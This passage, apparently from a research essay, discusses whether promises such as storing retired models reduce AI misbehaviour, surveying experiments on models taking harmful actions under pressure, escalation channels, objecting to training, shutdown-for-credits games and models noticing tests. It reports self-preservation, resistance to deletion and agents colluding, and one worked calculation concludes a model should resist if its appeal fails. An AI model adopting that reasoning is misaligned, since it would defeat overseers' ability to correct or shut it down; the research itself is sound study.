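Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a very capable AI will recognise a true promise, for the same reason that such an AI is hard to fool with fake tests. But an AI that knows how often researchers invent situations may doubt even a true promise. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers offered to deploy a model and let it spend at least 60% of its time coding if it revealed its true goal. As Carlsmith understands it, Anthropic did not follow through.

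*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues more broadly that AIs have no reason to believe humans are looking after their welfare, and no way to respond when humans break a promise. It adds that humans will be unable to enforce cooperation once AIs surpass them. Distrust alone can cause a conflict that neither side wants. In the game that *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes, an AI may prefer peace as long as humans trust it, but there is a second equilibrium in which each side attacks the other.

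Carlsmith suggests putting evidence of a promise in public records that are hard to fake, having staff take lie-detector tests, and reserving a communication channel that nobody ever uses to deceive the AI. Anthropic's storage policy has some of these advantages. The company announced it publicly, so later models may read about it in many independent sources. Opus 3 may also be evidence, because thousands of people can see that the company has kept a retired model running. A model still has to believe that what it reads is genuine and that the company will treat it as it treated its predecessors.

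### Tests on language models

The safety case for storage is based largely on simulations in which models had few good options. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in fictional scenarios. According to the company's announcement, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models that normally refused harmful requests sometimes took harmful actions when this was necessary to pursue their goals. The behaviour appeared in models from different companies, so one company's training methods probably don't explain it. When it published the study, Anthropic knew of no similar behaviour outside tests.

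These scenarios show what models may do when their best cooperative option is very poor. Anthropic built the scenarios to put models under pressure, so they are weak evidence of how often models would misbehave in ordinary work.

Wiser Human, an AI safety organisation, used one of the scenarios to test whether a better cooperative option would help. It borrowed methods that companies use to discourage misconduct by their staff, who may have a grievance and no acceptable way to raise it. Some versions gave the model a channel for escalating concerns, and some included compliance bulletins. Across ten models, none of which were retrained, the rate of harmful behaviour was 38.7% without these measures and 0.85% with the most effective of them.

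This is a very large effect for a benefit that every model received, whether or not it behaved well. It is hard to explain by payoffs alone, as the result of models comparing their options and finding the new one better. Suppose the model in the storage example faces deletion and can appeal first, without losing anything, with a 10% chance of staying in use. Appealing and then accepting the decision is worth 1. Appealing and then resisting if the appeal fails is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The model should therefore appeal, but it should also resist if the appeal fails, unless appealing has made the company more alert and reduced the chance that resistance succeeds to below 10%.

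A channel for complaints may therefore only delay resistance by a model that cares about the outcome. The channel may also work because, together with the bulletins, it shows the model what its employer considers proper, and perhaps that someone is watching. A model that has learned to follow such cues might behave well even if it knew that every appeal would fail.

Wiser Human also worries that models could misuse such a channel. In longer tasks, a model might report or discredit people who could later threaten its autonomy. The channel would then increase the value of the uncooperative option as well.

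Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish's experiment with Claude 3 Opus gives another reason to doubt that material rewards explain much. They gave the model a chance to object to training it disagreed with, and in some cases also offered it money. Adding money did no better than the chance to object alone. Perhaps the model did not want money or did not believe it would be paid. The chance to object may also have given it most of what it wanted, which was to avoid the training.

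### Payoffs or cues

In October 2026, Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested whether three models, GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1, would change their behaviour when their payoffs changed. They were interested in how AIs treat each other, partly because agents built on OpenAI models had recently cooperated in security incidents, sometimes to the detriment of their own tasks.

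Perrault and Wilder told each model that it had to earn credits by completing tasks and pay 10 credits a round for its upkeep, and that the system would shut it down permanently if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose between packages of work that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. Perrault and Wilder varied the payments, the information the model had about its partner, and whether future partners would see its choices.

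Some of the results look like a response to incentives. When GPT Sol 5.6 learned that future partners would see its record, it put more weight on its partner's credits and gave up more of the tasks it preferred. GLM 5.3 also became more generous towards partners unlike itself. We would expect this from agents that look ahead, because a good reputation was now worth more to them.

Other results depended on a single word. GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown if this earned 10,000 credits for its "continuation", but almost never did so for a "fork". The prompts described both as a copy of the whole conversation so far, and the credits were the same, so the difference must come from how the model interpreted the two words. It may have regarded a continuation as itself and a fork as someone else.

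Claude Fable 5.1 cooperated with almost everyone. It valued other models' credits as highly as its own and let itself be shut down to keep them running. Making its choices public changed little. It was less protective of a partner that spent its spare credits on video games. An untargeted benefit could hardly improve the behaviour of an agent like this, because its gap is already negative. The estimates are not equally reliable, since in one condition Fable refused to choose in 43 of 48 cases, leaving only five answers.

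GPT Sol 5.6 and GLM 5.3 became much less cooperative when the prompt described the situation as an evaluation that researchers would run many times and defined success as a high average number of credits. Under the same prompt, Fable began to favour copies of itself over other models. The new instructions changed what counted as doing well, so the models could have been responding to a payoff, to a cue about what the researchers wanted, or to both.

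The models' reasoning is not enough to establish their motives. GLM 5.3's full reasoning usually mentioned the motive that its behaviour suggested, but the summaries available for GPT Sol 5.6 sometimes left it out almost entirely. It is also hard to tell whether the models took the scenario seriously. In the ordinary cases that Perrault and Wilder sampled, GLM 5.3 mentioned that it might be in a test or simulation 19% of the time, and Fable 4%. Even when the prompt said that they were in an evaluation, GLM 5.3 mentioned this only 46% of the time and Fable 29%, so a model's silence is poor evidence that it believes the situation is real.

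Perrault and Wilder warn that today's models' dispositions in this area are not very stable, and that a change of framing can dramatically alter their behavior. The same caution applies to the escalation channel, because the measures that improved the model's options also included instructions on how to behave.

None of these experiments offered to store a model. A useful test would keep the wording of the promise as similar as possible and change only the numbers, such as the chance that resistance succeeds or the chance that a model caught resisting will still be stored. A model that weighed its options would resist more often when resistance was more likely to succeed, and less often when resisting put its storage at risk. A model that behaved equally well in every version would probably be responding to reassurance or instructions.

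A developer might be satisfied with either result, since a few reassuring sentences cost even less than storage. But Perrault and Wilder expect developers to give future agents more stable dispositions, because agents that work independently for long periods will need them. Reassuring words may do much less to change the behaviour of a model with settled goals. Such a model would have more reason to consider the value of the promise and whether it would receive the benefit anyway.
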